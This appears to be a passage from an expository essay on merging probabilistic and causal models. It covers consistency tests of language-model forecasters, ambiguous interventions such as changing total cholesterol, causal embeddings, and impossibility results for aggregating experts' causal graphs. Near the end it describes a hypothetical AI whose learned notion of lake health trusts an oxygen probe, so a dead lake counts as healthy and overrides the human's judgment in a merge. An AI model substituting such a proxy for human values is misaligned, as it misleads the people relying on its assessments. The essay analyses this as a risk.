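In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models including GPT-4o and o1-preview against ten such rules. One rule was that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and another was that P(A) times P(B given A) must equal P(A and B). They gave most forecasters 5,000 sets of related questions about future events and found that the more consistent forecasters also made better predictions. For some rules about conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9.

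Other researchers have looked for conflicts like those in Bell experiments. In *A Model of Anaphoric Ambiguities using Sheaf Theoretic Quantum-like Contextuality and BERT* (2022), Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield took word probabilities for sentences with ambiguous pronouns from BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. They found many contextual examples using a criterion from sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics that studies when local data fit together into a whole. The criterion allows for some disagreement about shared variables. *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models* (2024) extended the search to a much larger set of sentences and reported contextuality by both the sheaf criterion and contextuality-by-default. However, BERT's probabilities for a missing word describe how people write, so they are a poor guide to what a model believes about a particular situation.

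In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer open-weight models such as GPT-OSS 20B. In a typical sentence, a mechanic tells a customer about a finished repair, and the model must choose "he" or "she" for the mechanic. An extra sentence beforehand refers to the customer as "he" or "she". This should make no difference, but the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's.

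By the contextuality-by-default test, shifts in the averages could not explain this dependence in 19% to 52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model. Yearsley and Halliwell's objection applies here too, because the model processes the customer's pronoun before it picks the mechanic's, and the customer's pronoun can influence that choice in ways that cancel out on average.

### Is the elicitation at fault?

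*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model's answers don't fit one distribution, its beliefs may be incoherent, or the method of asking may distort coherent beliefs.

If the distortion is random, averaging should remove it. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from persistent gaps. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equal average gaps, but GLM's were mostly noise, so averaging over several samples would shrink them. Much of Gemini's gap persisted across all three wordings. Potash detected no persistent gap for Claude Opus 5.5 and only a small one for GPT-6.1 Sol.

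Averaging repeated answers cannot correct a bias they all share. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. For Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what its random variation would produce.

They also measured Qwen3.8-27B in two ways. When they used the probability it gave to "yes" as the next word, the average miss was 0.293, mostly because the two probabilities had too low a total. When they asked it to write down a probability, the average miss was 0.122, and the total was usually too high. The model and the questions were the same, so at least one of the two methods must distort whatever beliefs Qwen has.

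In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal activity rather than its answers, how strongly it treats a statement as true. They tested 12 open-weight models on pairs of statements, along with conditionals of the form "given x, P". The estimates fit a joint distribution exactly for at most 0.21% of pairs, but the typical adjustment needed to make them fit was small, about 1.5 percentage points for statements about cities and 5 to 6 points for medicine and word definitions. The classifiers can introduce errors of their own, so these results don't settle whether the models' beliefs are incoherent.

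A more promising approach is to compare a model's answers with its behaviour. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test that we can apply to the lake. Suppose an AI always gives a 40% chance of low oxygen, but switches on the aerators mostly on days when oxygen is low. Then the AI is acting on information that its stated probability leaves out. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief from many different responses and measures how much of it a single stated probability captures. For the best models, the stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full inferred belief, but weak models did much worse.

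The elicitation method is therefore a plausible cause of the gaps in the best models, where the remaining gaps are small. It is a less convincing explanation for models whose gaps persist when the prompts are reworded. Some apparent conflicts are legitimate, because a prompt can ask for a different point of view. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends giving the model a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing coherence only within that role.

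### Building a joint model from answers that conflict

Even small gaps matter when joining two world models. In the lake example, the four tables conflicted by 5 percentage points, and changing each figure by 1.25 points would have removed the conflict. That is less than the average gap for GPT-6.1 Sol. Before blaming a translation for a conflict of this size, we should check whether the human's answers are consistent with each other, and whether the AI's are.

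If the elicited probabilities have no joint distribution, we could replace them with the nearest set that does. But the new probabilities would no longer match the person's or model's answers, and they might not be any closer to the truth. Paleka and colleagues tried a similar repair, making a forecaster adjust its answers to related questions until they agreed. Its answers became more consistent under the rules used for the repair, but not under other rules, and its forecasts did not become more accurate.

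We could instead ask for all the variables at once, which avoids conflicts in the same way as labelling H1, H2, A1 and A2 on the same days. A language model could repeatedly write a full description of a day at the lake, and a person could fill in a complete form for each day. But changing the order of the items could change the joint distribution, and a coherent set of descriptions need not match the beliefs that the person or model acts on.

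The last option is to let a variable mean something different in each question, as contextuality-by-default does. If we also drop the requirement that the different versions stay close, a joint distribution always exists, because the tables no longer share any variables. But then "healthy" in a question about fish is unrelated to "healthy" in a question about A1, and a translation of one gives no information about the other.

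## Causal models at different levels of detail

Even when the probabilities of two models fit one joint distribution, their claims about interventions may not fit one causal model. This happens most easily when one model merges things that the other keeps separate. In the lake example, removing phosphate and removing mercury both restore the lake's health, but they affect the fish differently. A medical case with the same structure has enough numbers to work through the problem in detail.

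### Total cholesterol

Blood contains two main types of cholesterol, LDL and HDL. LDL promotes heart disease and HDL prevents it, but researchers at first considered only total cholesterol. As *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein et al., 2017) describes, several trials used diets to change this total, and some found that a higher total lowered the risk of heart disease while others found that it raised the risk.

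In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) work through the case with invented probabilities. HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL in 40%, and the two are independent. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
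| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 |

A researcher who measures only the total merges the two middle rows. Among people with a medium total, heart disease then has probability

(0.12 · 0.1 + 0.32 · 0.8) / 0.44 = 0.61.

This figure comes from summing the finer table, so the finer model refines the coarse one as far as probabilities go.

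Suppose the researcher also claims that bringing everybody's total cholesterol to medium would make the probability of heart disease 0.61. In the finer model, this can be done by making HDL high and LDL low, which gives 0.1, or by making HDL low and LDL high, which gives 0.8. The rate in the whole population is 0.48, so the first policy would lower it and the second would raise it. Spirtes and Scheines call an intervention like this *ambiguous*. The coarse claim has no single meaning in the finer model, and neither way of carrying out the intervention gives 0.61.

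A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. If everyone in the treatment group takes the same drug, the trial tests only that drug's particular combination of changes in HDL and LDL, and the result looks like an effect of total cholesterol. Spirtes and Scheines point out that nothing in the trial would show that a different drug could have the opposite effect.

Redescribing a system with new variables can change what an intervention means, even when no information is lost. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes describes two particles by their positions, P1 and P2, and then redescribes them by C = 2·P1 + P2 and D = P1 + 2·P2. Each pair determines the other, so every probability carries over. But if the particles are at 2 and 3 and somebody moves the first one to 0, C falls from 7 to 3 and D from 8 to 6. An intervention on one variable in the first description therefore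 changes both variables in the second.

The two descriptions still have a joint causal model, because setting C while holding D fixed determines the positions of both particles. A model that contains only total cholesterol has no second variable to hold fixed, so "change the total" is ambiguous. Adding the difference between LDL and HDL to the model would remove the ambiguity, since the total could then be changed while the difference is held fixed.

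### Requiring every way to have the same effect

One remedy is to merge two states only if it makes no difference which of them an intervention brings about. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call this the *abstract invariance condition*. Beckers and Halpern express the same idea by requiring that clustered variables "work the same way" under the permitted interventions.

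Spirtes and Scheines give a second set of probabilities that meets the condition for heart disease. The risk is now 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 for a low, medium or high total, so setting the total to medium gives 0.3 whichever type of cholesterol is high. But their model also contains Disease 1, which has probability 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is low. Setting the total to medium could therefore give either probability for Disease 1. A merged variable can thus work for one outcome and fail for another, so adding an outcome to a sound coarse model can make the model ambiguous.

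Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, state the condition for linear models. Let the total be A = Σ αj·Aj, and let each unit of component Aj change the outcome by βj. Every way of raising A by one unit has the same effect if there is a number τ with

βj = τ · αj, for every component j.

If A is years of education and the outcome is later wages, extra time in kindergarten would have to affect wages as much as the same extra time in high school.

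This condition is hard to meet. It holds when the outcome responds to the total itself, as a lift responds to the combined weight of its passengers, and otherwise only by numerical coincidence. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) goes further and doubts that any such condition, however weak, holds for the broad variables people discuss in everyday life, because the effects of changing them depend so heavily on how they are changed.

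We can also measure how badly the condition fails. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) does this by comparing the coarse model's prediction with the results of different fine interventions that match the same coarse one. In the first cholesterol example, the prediction of 0.61 is off by 0.51 if the intervention works through HDL and by 0.19 if it works through LDL.

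### Specifying how the intervention happens

The other remedy is to say how people will carry out the intervention. Let w be the share of people who reach a medium total with high HDL and low LDL, while the rest reach it the other way. In the first example, the probability of heart disease is then

0.1 · w + 0.8 · (1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.7 · w.

Any coarse claim between 0.1 and 0.8 is correct for exactly one value of w, and a claim outside that range conflicts with the finer model regardless of the method.

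*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires this information from the modeller, who might say, for example, that people will change their total cholesterol only through a few diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL. A narrower set of diets can make the coarse model more accurate. Tsao and colleagues argue that every causal claim about a total presupposes some distribution over its components, even if nobody states it.

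An obvious choice is to set w to the proportion in the population, where 0.12/0.44, or 27%, of people with a medium total have high HDL. This gives 0.61, so the researcher's original claim was correct for an intervention that reproduces this proportion.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) considers an interpretation that makes this choice part of the intervention's definition. An action counts as setting total cholesterol only if it leaves the relation between total cholesterol and heart disease unchanged. A drug that works entirely through HDL would then count as an intervention on both total cholesterol and heart disease, so it could not refute the coarse model. The drawback is that a doctor can't use the model to predict a new drug's effects without first knowing whether the drug preserves that relation.

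Copying the population's mix must also mean setting HDL and LDL to those values, not just looking at people who happen to have a medium total. Tsao and colleagues consider a case where the components share a cause with the outcome but have no effect on it. People with different totals would then differ in the outcome, even though changing the total would not change the outcome.

Specifying the method can also change the causal graph. In an example from Xia and Bareinboim, two insurance companies sell two cheap plans and an expensive one. Claims succeed with probability 0.9 under the first cheap plan and 0.1 under the second, whichever company sells it. The first cheap plan makes up 80% of the first company's cheap-plan sales and 20% of the second company's.

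Suppose a coarse model records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive, and "choose a cheap plan" means drawing one of the cheap plans in the proportions the company usually sells them. A claim then succeeds with probability 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second. The coarse graph therefore needs an arrow from company to claim, which the finer graph lacks because the company makes no difference once we fix the exact plan. Merging the plans and keeping only the old arrows would leave this arrow out.

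### Claims that need different specifications

Two coarse claims can each be compatible with the finer model and still conflict with each other. Suppose a drug trial finds that the probability of heart disease is 0.24 when the total is set to medium, and a diet trial finds that it is 0.66. The first result requires w = 0.8 and the second w = 0.2. Both trials can be right, but a joint model can reproduce both results only if it treats "set the total to medium" as two different interventions, one for the drug and one for the diet.

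The conflict is harder to notice when the claims concern different outcomes. The probability of Disease 1 after the total is set to medium is 0.2 + 0.7 · w. This and the probability of heart disease sum to 1 for every value of w. So if one study reports 0.24 for heart disease and another reports 0.34 for Disease 1, no single way of setting the total produces both. Each figure lies within its own range, so a researcher who checked the outcomes one at a time would find nothing wrong.

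Even the direction of cause and effect can depend on how the coarse variables are changed. *Phenomenological Causality* has a toy model in which X1 affects Y1 and Y2 affects X2. A coarse model keeps only X, the average of X1 and X2, and Y, the average of Y1 and Y2. Someone who changes the averages through X1 and Y1 will find that X affects Y and that Y has no effect on X. Someone who changes them through X2 and Y2 will find the opposite. The same four-variable model explains both of the resulting coarse graphs.

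Social scientists face this problem when they can't run experiments. They often look for an *instrument*, a variable that shifts the cause and affects the outcome in no other way. Restaurant prices, for example, have served as an instrument for the effect of calorie intake on body mass. Tsao and colleagues show that when the cause is a total, the estimated effect depends on which components the instrument shifts.

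Suppose a total is the sum of two components, where each unit of the first adds 1 to the outcome and each unit of the second adds 2. An instrument that shifts only the first component gives an estimated effect of 1 per unit of the total, one that shifts only the second gives 2, and one that shifts both equally gives 1.5. Each estimate is correct for interventions that change the components in the same proportions as the instrument did. A policy that raises the first component by 2 and lowers the second by 1 raises the total by 1 but leaves the outcome unchanged.

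If different instruments give different estimates, the total may therefore be ambiguous. Equal estimates are weaker evidence that it is unambiguous, because two instruments might shift the components in the same proportions.

### Causal embeddings

So far, one of the two models has contained all the detail. More often, each model is more detailed than the other in some places and leaves things out in others, as in the two forest models of Schooltink and Zennaro. The first contains hunting by humans, berries, deer and squirrels. The second contains wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. The target is a coarser model with four variables: humans, predators, deer and squirrels.

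A causal abstraction would map a detailed model onto the whole of the coarser one, but neither forest model covers all four variables. Schooltink and Zennaro therefore define a *causal embedding*, which maps a detailed model onto part of a coarser one. It assigns detailed variables to coarse ones and gives a rule for computing each coarse value. One coarse variable must affect another exactly when one of its detailed counterparts affects a counterpart of the other. Common causes must match in the same way.

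| Coarse variable | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Humans | – |
| Predators | – | Wolves + eagles |
| Deer | Deer | Red deer + fallow deer |
| Squirrels | Squirrels | Squirrels |

As with a refinement, an embedding is consistent if the order of intervening and coarsening makes no difference.

Given several detailed causal models and a map from each into one set of coarse variables, the *multi-resolution marginal problem* is to find all causal models over the coarse variables that are consistent with every detailed one. Schooltink and Zennaro prove that if all the detailed models embed consistently into the same coarse model, and no map leaves out a variable, then that coarse model is a solution. The theorem has versions for observed frequencies, interventions and counterfactuals. The map for the first forest model leaves out the berries, so the theorem applies only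 if we treat the berries as an unobserved influence on the deer and squirrels.

The proof is short because the definition of a consistent embedding already contains most of what a solution needs. We can use the theorem to recognise a solution, but not to determine when one exists. For probabilities, we can determine this from earlier results, because applying the maps turns the problem into an ordinary marginal problem. The two forest models share only the numbers of deer and squirrels, so they have a joint distribution whenever both give the same distribution for that pair of numbers.

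Interventions are more difficult, and the cholesterol problem arises again. Schooltink and Zennaro say that a joint model that is consistent under interventions is immediate to define. But in their simulation of the forest, each fallow deer reduces the number of squirrels by 0.5, while red deer have no effect on squirrels. With every random input set to 1, the forest has 135 fallow deer, 55 red deer and 23 squirrels. Setting the number of deer to the same total of 190 leaves no squirrels if the deer are all fallow, and 90 if they are all red.

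Adding a predator also has an ambiguous effect on the number of squirrels. Before rounding, an extra wolf adds half a squirrel because it removes one fallow deer. An extra eagle removes two fallow deer, which adds one squirrel, but it also directly removes five squirrels, for a net loss of four. A coarse model of this forest can be consistent only if somebody specifies which deer and which predators an intervention changes.

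Consistent embeddings may also leave several joint models possible, as the sensor readings did for the lake. In Schooltink and Zennaro's example, X affects Y in one model and Y affects Z in the other, which leaves open how Z depends on X once Y is known. Schooltink and Zennaro conjecture that the joint distributions are unique if each causal arrow and each common cause is constrained by at least one embedding.

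### Merging the forest data

Schooltink and Zennaro also used the maps to pool data. They drew 2,000 samples from the first model and 4,000 from the second, converted both sets to the coarse variables, and estimated how the numbers of deer and squirrels vary together. They measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when an estimate matches the true distribution exactly. The first model's samples gave a divergence of 0.34, the second model's gave 0.77, and the merged samples gave 0.22.

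Merging helped, as one would expect from a larger sample. Oddly, the sample of 4,000 did worse than the sample of 2,000, though both came from the same simulated forest. The test also covers only the frequencies of two variables that both datasets contain, so it does not show whether the causal claims are compatible.

Humans and predators never appear in the same dataset. To estimate their joint distribution, Schooltink and Zennaro filled in each missing value using the two most similar records, a method they call naive and illustrative. The estimate was close enough to serve as an approximation, but the data alone do not determine the joint distribution.

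### From a shared coarsening to a common refinement

Two papers extend the search for a shared coarser model to networks of agents. D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025), in *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, give each agent its own causal model and link two agents only if their models have a common coarsening that is consistent under interventions. Knowledge passes between linked agents through that coarsening and loses detail. D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2025), in *Networks of Causal Abstractions*, study when every agent in such a network can hold a model that agrees with its neighbours' across every link. They built a five-agent trading system from industry portfolio returns and recovered its links from the agents' distributions with high precision. Neither paper assumes a single true model behind the agents' models. The triangle of tables in which every pair differs shows that even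 full agreement across the links does not guarantee a joint model.

The coarse forest model covers more of the forest than either detailed model, but it is still a common coarsening. A common refinement must include all seven distinct variables: humans, berries, wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels.

The refinement also needs causal claims that neither model contains. The first model shows how berries affect the total number of deer, but not how the effect divides between the two species. In the simulation, raising the berry supply from 1 to 2 adds 300 fallow deer and 200 red deer, but adding 400 and 100 would give the same total. The refinement must also specify how hunting relates to wolves and eagles, which neither model covers.

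Finally, the refinement has to specify which changes in the two species correspond to changing the number of deer in the first model. Suppose that, in that model, each extra deer reduces the number of squirrels by 0.35. Since each extra fallow deer reduces it by 0.5 and red deer have no effect, 70% of the extra deer must be fallow. If the reduction in the first model were 0.6, no mix of the two species could reproduce it.

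## Experts whose causal graphs disagree

Two models can use the same variables at the same level of detail and still differ on what causes what. In *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014) imagine an aid agency that asks three experts what causes famine in a region. Each expert draws a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. All three agree that rainfall affects crop yield and that crop yield affects famine, but they disagree about the role of political conflict.

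| Model | Direct causes of crop yield | Direct causes of famine |
|---|---|---|
| Yield-only | Rainfall, conflict | Yield |
| Direct-only | Rainfall | Yield, conflict |
| Both-ways | Rainfall, conflict | Yield, conflict |

The disagreement matters to the agency because it should protect farms if conflict causes famine by disrupting farming, but that won't be enough if conflict disrupts the distribution of food.

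### Voting on the arrows

One option is to ignore the graphs and average the experts' probabilities, but the average can violate a causal claim that all the experts accept. Suppose two experts agree that drought and political instability are independent, but one gives each event probability 0.1 and the other gives each 0.5. The average probability of both events together is (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13, whereas independence would require 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.09. In the averaged model, a drought therefore raises the probability of instability from 0.30 to 0.43, which neither expert believes. Bradley and colleagues note that geometric averages have the same problem.

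They therefore propose settling the graph first and averaging the probabilities for each variable afterwards. The obvious way to settle the graph is a majority vote on each arrow. But suppose the three experts hold these views instead:

- Expert 1: yield affects famine, and famine affects conflict.
- Expert 2: famine affects conflict, and conflict affects yield.
- Expert 3: conflict affects yield, and yield affects famine.

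Two of the three experts drew each arrow, so the majority graph has a cycle from yield to famine to conflict and back to yield, although no expert's own graph has one.

Bradley and colleagues show that the problem is not specific to majority voting. They consider four conditions on a rule for combining graphs:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for any acyclic graphs the experts might draw.
- *Acyclicity*: the combined graph never contains a circle of arrows.
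- *Unbiasedness*: whether the combined graph includes an arrow depends only on which experts draw that arrow, and the rule does not favour including arrows over leaving them out.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no expert whose graph always becomes the combined graph.

With three or more variables, no rule meets all four. This follows from a more general theorem about logically connected yes-or-no questions, which Dietrich and List (2005) proved in *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation*.

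In the proof, a group of experts is *winning* for an arrow if the rule includes that arrow whenever exactly the members of that group draw it. Unbiasedness implies that if we split the experts into two groups, exactly one of them is winning for each arrow. Acyclicity then implies that the same groups are winning for every arrow, and that a winning group is still winning if more experts join it.

Suppose experts 1 and 3 form a winning group, and so do experts 1 and 2. In the example above, the combined graph must include the arrows from yield to famine and from famine to conflict. To avoid a cycle, it must leave out the arrow from conflict to yield, which experts 2 and 3 drew. So experts 2 and 3 are not a winning group, which means expert 1 wins alone.

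The overlap of any two winning groups also wins, so taking overlaps repeatedly leads to a smallest winning group, which can't be empty. If it had two or more members, we could split it into two parts, neither of which would win. The group of everyone outside the first part would then win, as would the group of everyone outside the second. Their overlap, which is everyone outside the smallest winning group, would also win. But a group and its complement can't both win, so the smallest winning group is a single expert, who is a dictator.

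For a human and an AI, part of this is obvious without the theorem. When one draws an arrow and the other doesn't, an unbiased rule has to follow one of them, and it must follow the same one whenever they disagree about that arrow. The theorem adds that the rule must follow the same party for every arrow. Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, prove a similar result for many other kinds of graph, including rankings of candidates and groupings of data.

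We can avoid cycles by relaxing a condition. If the experts agree on the order of events and only draw arrows forwards in time, no cycle can arise. We can also require a larger majority, keeping an arrow only if more than (m − 1)/m of the experts draw it, where m is the number of variables. Fewer than 1/m of the experts then leave out any given arrow we keep. A cycle has at most m arrows, so if the kept arrows formed one, at least one expert would have drawn all of it. That is impossible because every expert's graph is acyclic.

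For the four famine variables, the rule requires agreement from more than three-quarters of the experts, so three experts must be unanimous. Applying it to the models in the table removes both arrows that start at conflict. In the combined graph, conflict then has no effect on famine, even though all three experts think it contributes.

A simple majority vote does better here. Two of the three experts draw each disputed arrow, so the vote keeps them all and produces the both-ways model, which has no cycle. But this model isn't a common refinement of the three. In the yield-only model, conflict cannot affect famine when crop yield is held fixed, and in the both-ways model it can. A missing arrow is also a causal claim, so a graph that includes every expert's arrows can still contradict an expert's model.

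### When one model dominates another

In *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020) merge only models that are compatible in a sense that preserves such claims. Their models are SCMs without probabilities for the outside inputs.

Suppose two models share a variable C. The first *dominates* the second for C if it meets three conditions:

1. Follow the arrows in the first model backwards from C, and on each path stop at the first variable that the second model also contains. The variables where you stop must be exactly the direct causes of C in the second model.
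2. In the first model, no outside input can affect C except through those direct causes.
3. If somebody sets all the other shared variables to any values they like, both models give C the same value.

Roughly, the dominating model may add steps between the causes and C, but it may not change what the causes do.

Suppose the human's model of the lake says that phosphate kills the fish and that tourists come only if there are fish. The AI's model says that phosphate causes algae and that algae kill the fish. With 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent", the equations are:

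| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Algae | – | algae = phosphate |
| Fish | fish = 1 − phosphate | fish = 1 − algae |
| Tourists | tourists = fish | – |

The AI's model dominates the human's for fish. Tracing back from fish in the AI's model, we pass algae, which the human's model lacks, and stop at phosphate, the only direct cause of fish in the human's model. Phosphate is also the only outside input, and for each of its settings, 0 and 1, both models give the same result for fish.

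Two models are compatible if they allow the same values for each shared variable and, for each shared variable that has an equation in at least one of them, one model dominates the other. The merged model contains all the variables from both. It takes the equation for each shared variable from the dominating model and every other equation from the only model that has it. For the lake, this gives algae = phosphate, fish = 1 − algae and tourists = fish. We can also use the merged model to work out whether treating the algae would bring back the tourists, which we couldn't do with either original model.

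Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the merged model is always acyclic. A statement about one expert's variables, including a statement about what would happen after an intervention, is true in the merged model if and only if it is true in that expert's model.

This makes the merged model a common refinement. The mapping back to either original drops the variables that the original lacks, and intervening before or after dropping them gives the same result. Since this agreement holds for each setting of the outside inputs, it extends to counterfactuals. If the experts also attach probabilities to those inputs, the probabilities have to fit one joint distribution, and checking whether they do is an ordinary marginal problem.

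The second condition is often too strict. Suppose the AI also knows that heatwaves cause algae. Heat can then kill the fish without any phosphate, which is impossible in the human's model. Alrajeh and colleagues allow the merge if the inputs that only one expert includes have a *default setting*, such as no heatwave. But the merged model then preserves the human's conclusions only in years without heatwaves.

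The approach also assumes that both experts mean the same thing by a shared variable, so it does not deal with ambiguous interventions like changing total cholesterol.

Alrajeh and colleagues present their method as a way around the impossibility theorem, and say it meets every condition except the neutral part of unbiasedness, which they consider unreasonable. But it does not seem to meet universal domain, since it does not merge incompatible models. If two models contain the same variables, the first compatibility condition requires them to have the same arrows and the third requires the same equations. So in the setting of the theorem, where all the experts use the same variables, the method merges only models that already agree.

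### Famine and domestic violence

The yield-only and direct-only models fail the test. Crop yield is the only direct cause of famine in one model, while conflict is also a direct cause in the other. Both models contain all these variables, so neither dominates the other for famine. Neither dominates for crop yield either, because conflict affects it in only one model.

The third condition points to an experiment whose result the two experts disagree about, in which crop yield is held fixed and the level of conflict is changed. In the direct-only model, this change affects famine for at least one level of yield, but in the yield-only model it never does. No joint model can reproduce both answers unless the experts have in mind different ways of changing the level of conflict.

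The agency still has to act. Alrajeh and colleagues suggest giving each expert an independent probability of being right, then ruling out combinations of experts who can't all be right. In their example, the probabilities are 0.4 for the yield-only expert, 0.6 for the direct-only expert and 0.5 for a new expert, whose model adds government corruption as a cause of conflict to the direct-only model. The last two experts can both be right. After rescaling, the yield-only model has probability 0.14, and the models in which conflict acts directly have a combined probability of 0.86. The agency can use these probabilities to choose a policy, but they only estimate who is right and don't resolve the experts' disagreement.

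The more successful example comes from research on domestic violence by Sampson and colleagues. In the first expert's model, arrest policy affects the amount of violence, as well as offenders' beliefs about whether their partners would report them. Violence leads to calls to the police, which lead to arrests. In the second expert's model, violence leads directly to arrests, and arrests affect repeat violence through formal punishment and informal social sanctions.

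The models share two variables, violence and arrests. For arrests, the first model adds the call to the police as an intermediate step, just as the AI's model added algae. For violence, it adds arrest policy as a cause.

The second addition needs an assumption. If arrest policy can change while everything that determines violence in the second model stays the same, the second expert will see violence rise or fall with no cause in that model. The merge works if every outside influence on arrest policy also influences violence in the second model, or if the second expert's claims apply only under a default policy. The equations must also agree, which nobody can check because the experts supplied only arrows and, for some of them, the direction of the effect. Sampson and colleagues merged the graphs anyway, just as Alrajeh and colleagues suggest. The merged graph connects arrest policy with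 repeat violence, which neither expert's graph does.

Models can also fail the test without contradicting each other. Alrajeh and colleagues compare accounts of radicalisation in prisons in Pennsylvania and Texas. Both accounts include disorder as a cause. In Pennsylvania, the disorder comes from corruption, lax management and letting prisoners roam freely. In Texas, it comes from rapid growth in prisoner numbers, the use of prisoners to keep order, and deprivation.

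Neither model of prison disorder dominates the other, but a richer model could include all six causes. Under a weaker definition of compatibility, the merged model has all six but leaves some of their combined effects undefined. For example, neither expert has said what happens in a prison with both corruption and rapid growth. A policymaker can still use the merged model for questions that have the same answer however those gaps are filled. So failing the original test doesn't prove that a common refinement is impossible. The famine models differ from this case because they imply conflicting results for the same experiment.

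### Experts with different focus areas

A missing arrow can mean that an expert tested for an effect and found none, or that the expert never considered one. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2018) separates these cases by recording which possible causes each expert considered for each variable.

In the example, a chemical reaction depends on the amounts of two reactants, A and B. These amounts depend on two inputs, A′ and B′, which range from 1 to 3. The temperature is freezing, cool or hot. One expert studies the reaction, and the other studies how B forms.

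| | Reaction expert | Reactant expert |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of A | A = A′ | A = A′ |
| Amount of B | B = B′ | B = B′ + 2 if freezing, otherwise B = B′ |
| Reaction occurs if | A + B is at least 9 (freezing), 5 (cool) or 4 (hot) | A + B is at least 5 |

The reaction expert never considered whether temperature affects B, and the reactant expert never considered whether temperature affects the reaction. The models are incompatible under Alrajeh and colleagues' conditions, which count each omission as a claim that temperature has no effect.

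Friedenberg and Halpern use a looser test. One model *can explain* another for a variable C if two conditions hold. First, the first model's expert considered every possible cause of C that the other expert considered. Second, whatever values those causes take, and for each value of C that the other model then allows, some setting of the outside inputs gives C that value in the first model.

The reaction expert's model can explain the reactant expert's results for the reaction if conditions were always cool. Under the same assumption, the reactant expert's model can explain the reaction expert's results for the amount of B. The merged model therefore takes the equation for the reaction from the reaction expert and the equation for B from the reactant expert.

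There are nine combinations of A′ and B′. Working through the equations gives the number of combinations that produce a reaction:

| Temperature | Reaction expert | Reactant expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Cool | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hot | 6 | 3 | 6 |

The merged model contradicts the reactant expert in freezing and hot conditions. It doesn't fully preserve the reaction expert's model either. Suppose it is freezing, B′ is 3, and somebody sets A to 5. In the reaction expert's model, B is 3, so A + B is 8 and there is no reaction. In the merged model, B is 5, so A + B is 10 and the reaction occurs.

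The merged model is thus a common refinement only of what the experts claim about cool conditions. If they did their experiments in those conditions, they may not be entitled to claim more, but we have still narrowed their models before joining them.

The looser test also loses some of the guarantees. Suppose A causes B and C causes D in one model, while B causes C and D causes A in the other. If neither expert considered any further causes, the models pass the test, but merging them creates the cycle A → B → C → D → A. Alrajeh and colleagues' conditions would reject this pair because both models contain all four variables, but each variable that has a cause in one model has none in the other.

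In another example, one expert says that C occurs when exactly one of A and B does, and the other says that A and B both copy D. In the merged model, A and B always have the same value, so C never occurs on its own, although both experts allow that it might. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore call two models incompatible if the merged model can't explain both. They prove that when it can, it is the simplest model that does so.

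### When the AI has considered more

Suppose that, for every shared variable, the AI has considered everything the human has and more. The human's model then cannot explain the AI's, because it fails the first part of the test. If the models are compatible, every shared variable gets the AI's equation, and the human contributes only the variables that the AI lacks. The AI resembles the dictator in the impossibility theorem, but it holds this position because it has considered more, and would lose it if the human considered more.

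This seems right for many factual questions. A human who never thought about heatwaves should want the AI to correct the claim that only phosphate kills fish. It is more worrying when the equation concerns something the human values.

Suppose the human judges the lake healthy whenever the fish stock is stable, and has considered nothing else. One AI has also considered restocking. In its equation, the lake is healthy if the stock is stable and nobody is restocking it. The human would probably accept this as an improvement. Another AI learned the word "healthy" from inspectors who trusted the oxygen probe. In its equation, the lake is healthy if the fish stock is stable or the probe reads normal.

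Both AIs can explain everything in the human's model. The first only has to suppose that nobody was restocking the lake, and the second that the probe was reading low. Either AI's equation would therefore replace the human's, and under the second AI's equation, a dead lake with a faulty probe counts as healthy.

Friedenberg and Halpern do suggest a way to penalise far-fetched explanations, which is to give less weight to merged models whose explanations need many different settings of the inputs. For example, suppose one expert finds that C is the sum of three quantities, while another, who considered the same quantities, says that C merely copies a fourth variable, D. The second model can explain the first only if D happens to have the right value each time, so it needs a new value of D for every possible sum. In one of their examples, dividing by the number of settings cuts the probability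 of a merged model from 0.29 to 0.14. But both explanations of the human's lake model need only one setting, so this penalty would not expose the second AI.

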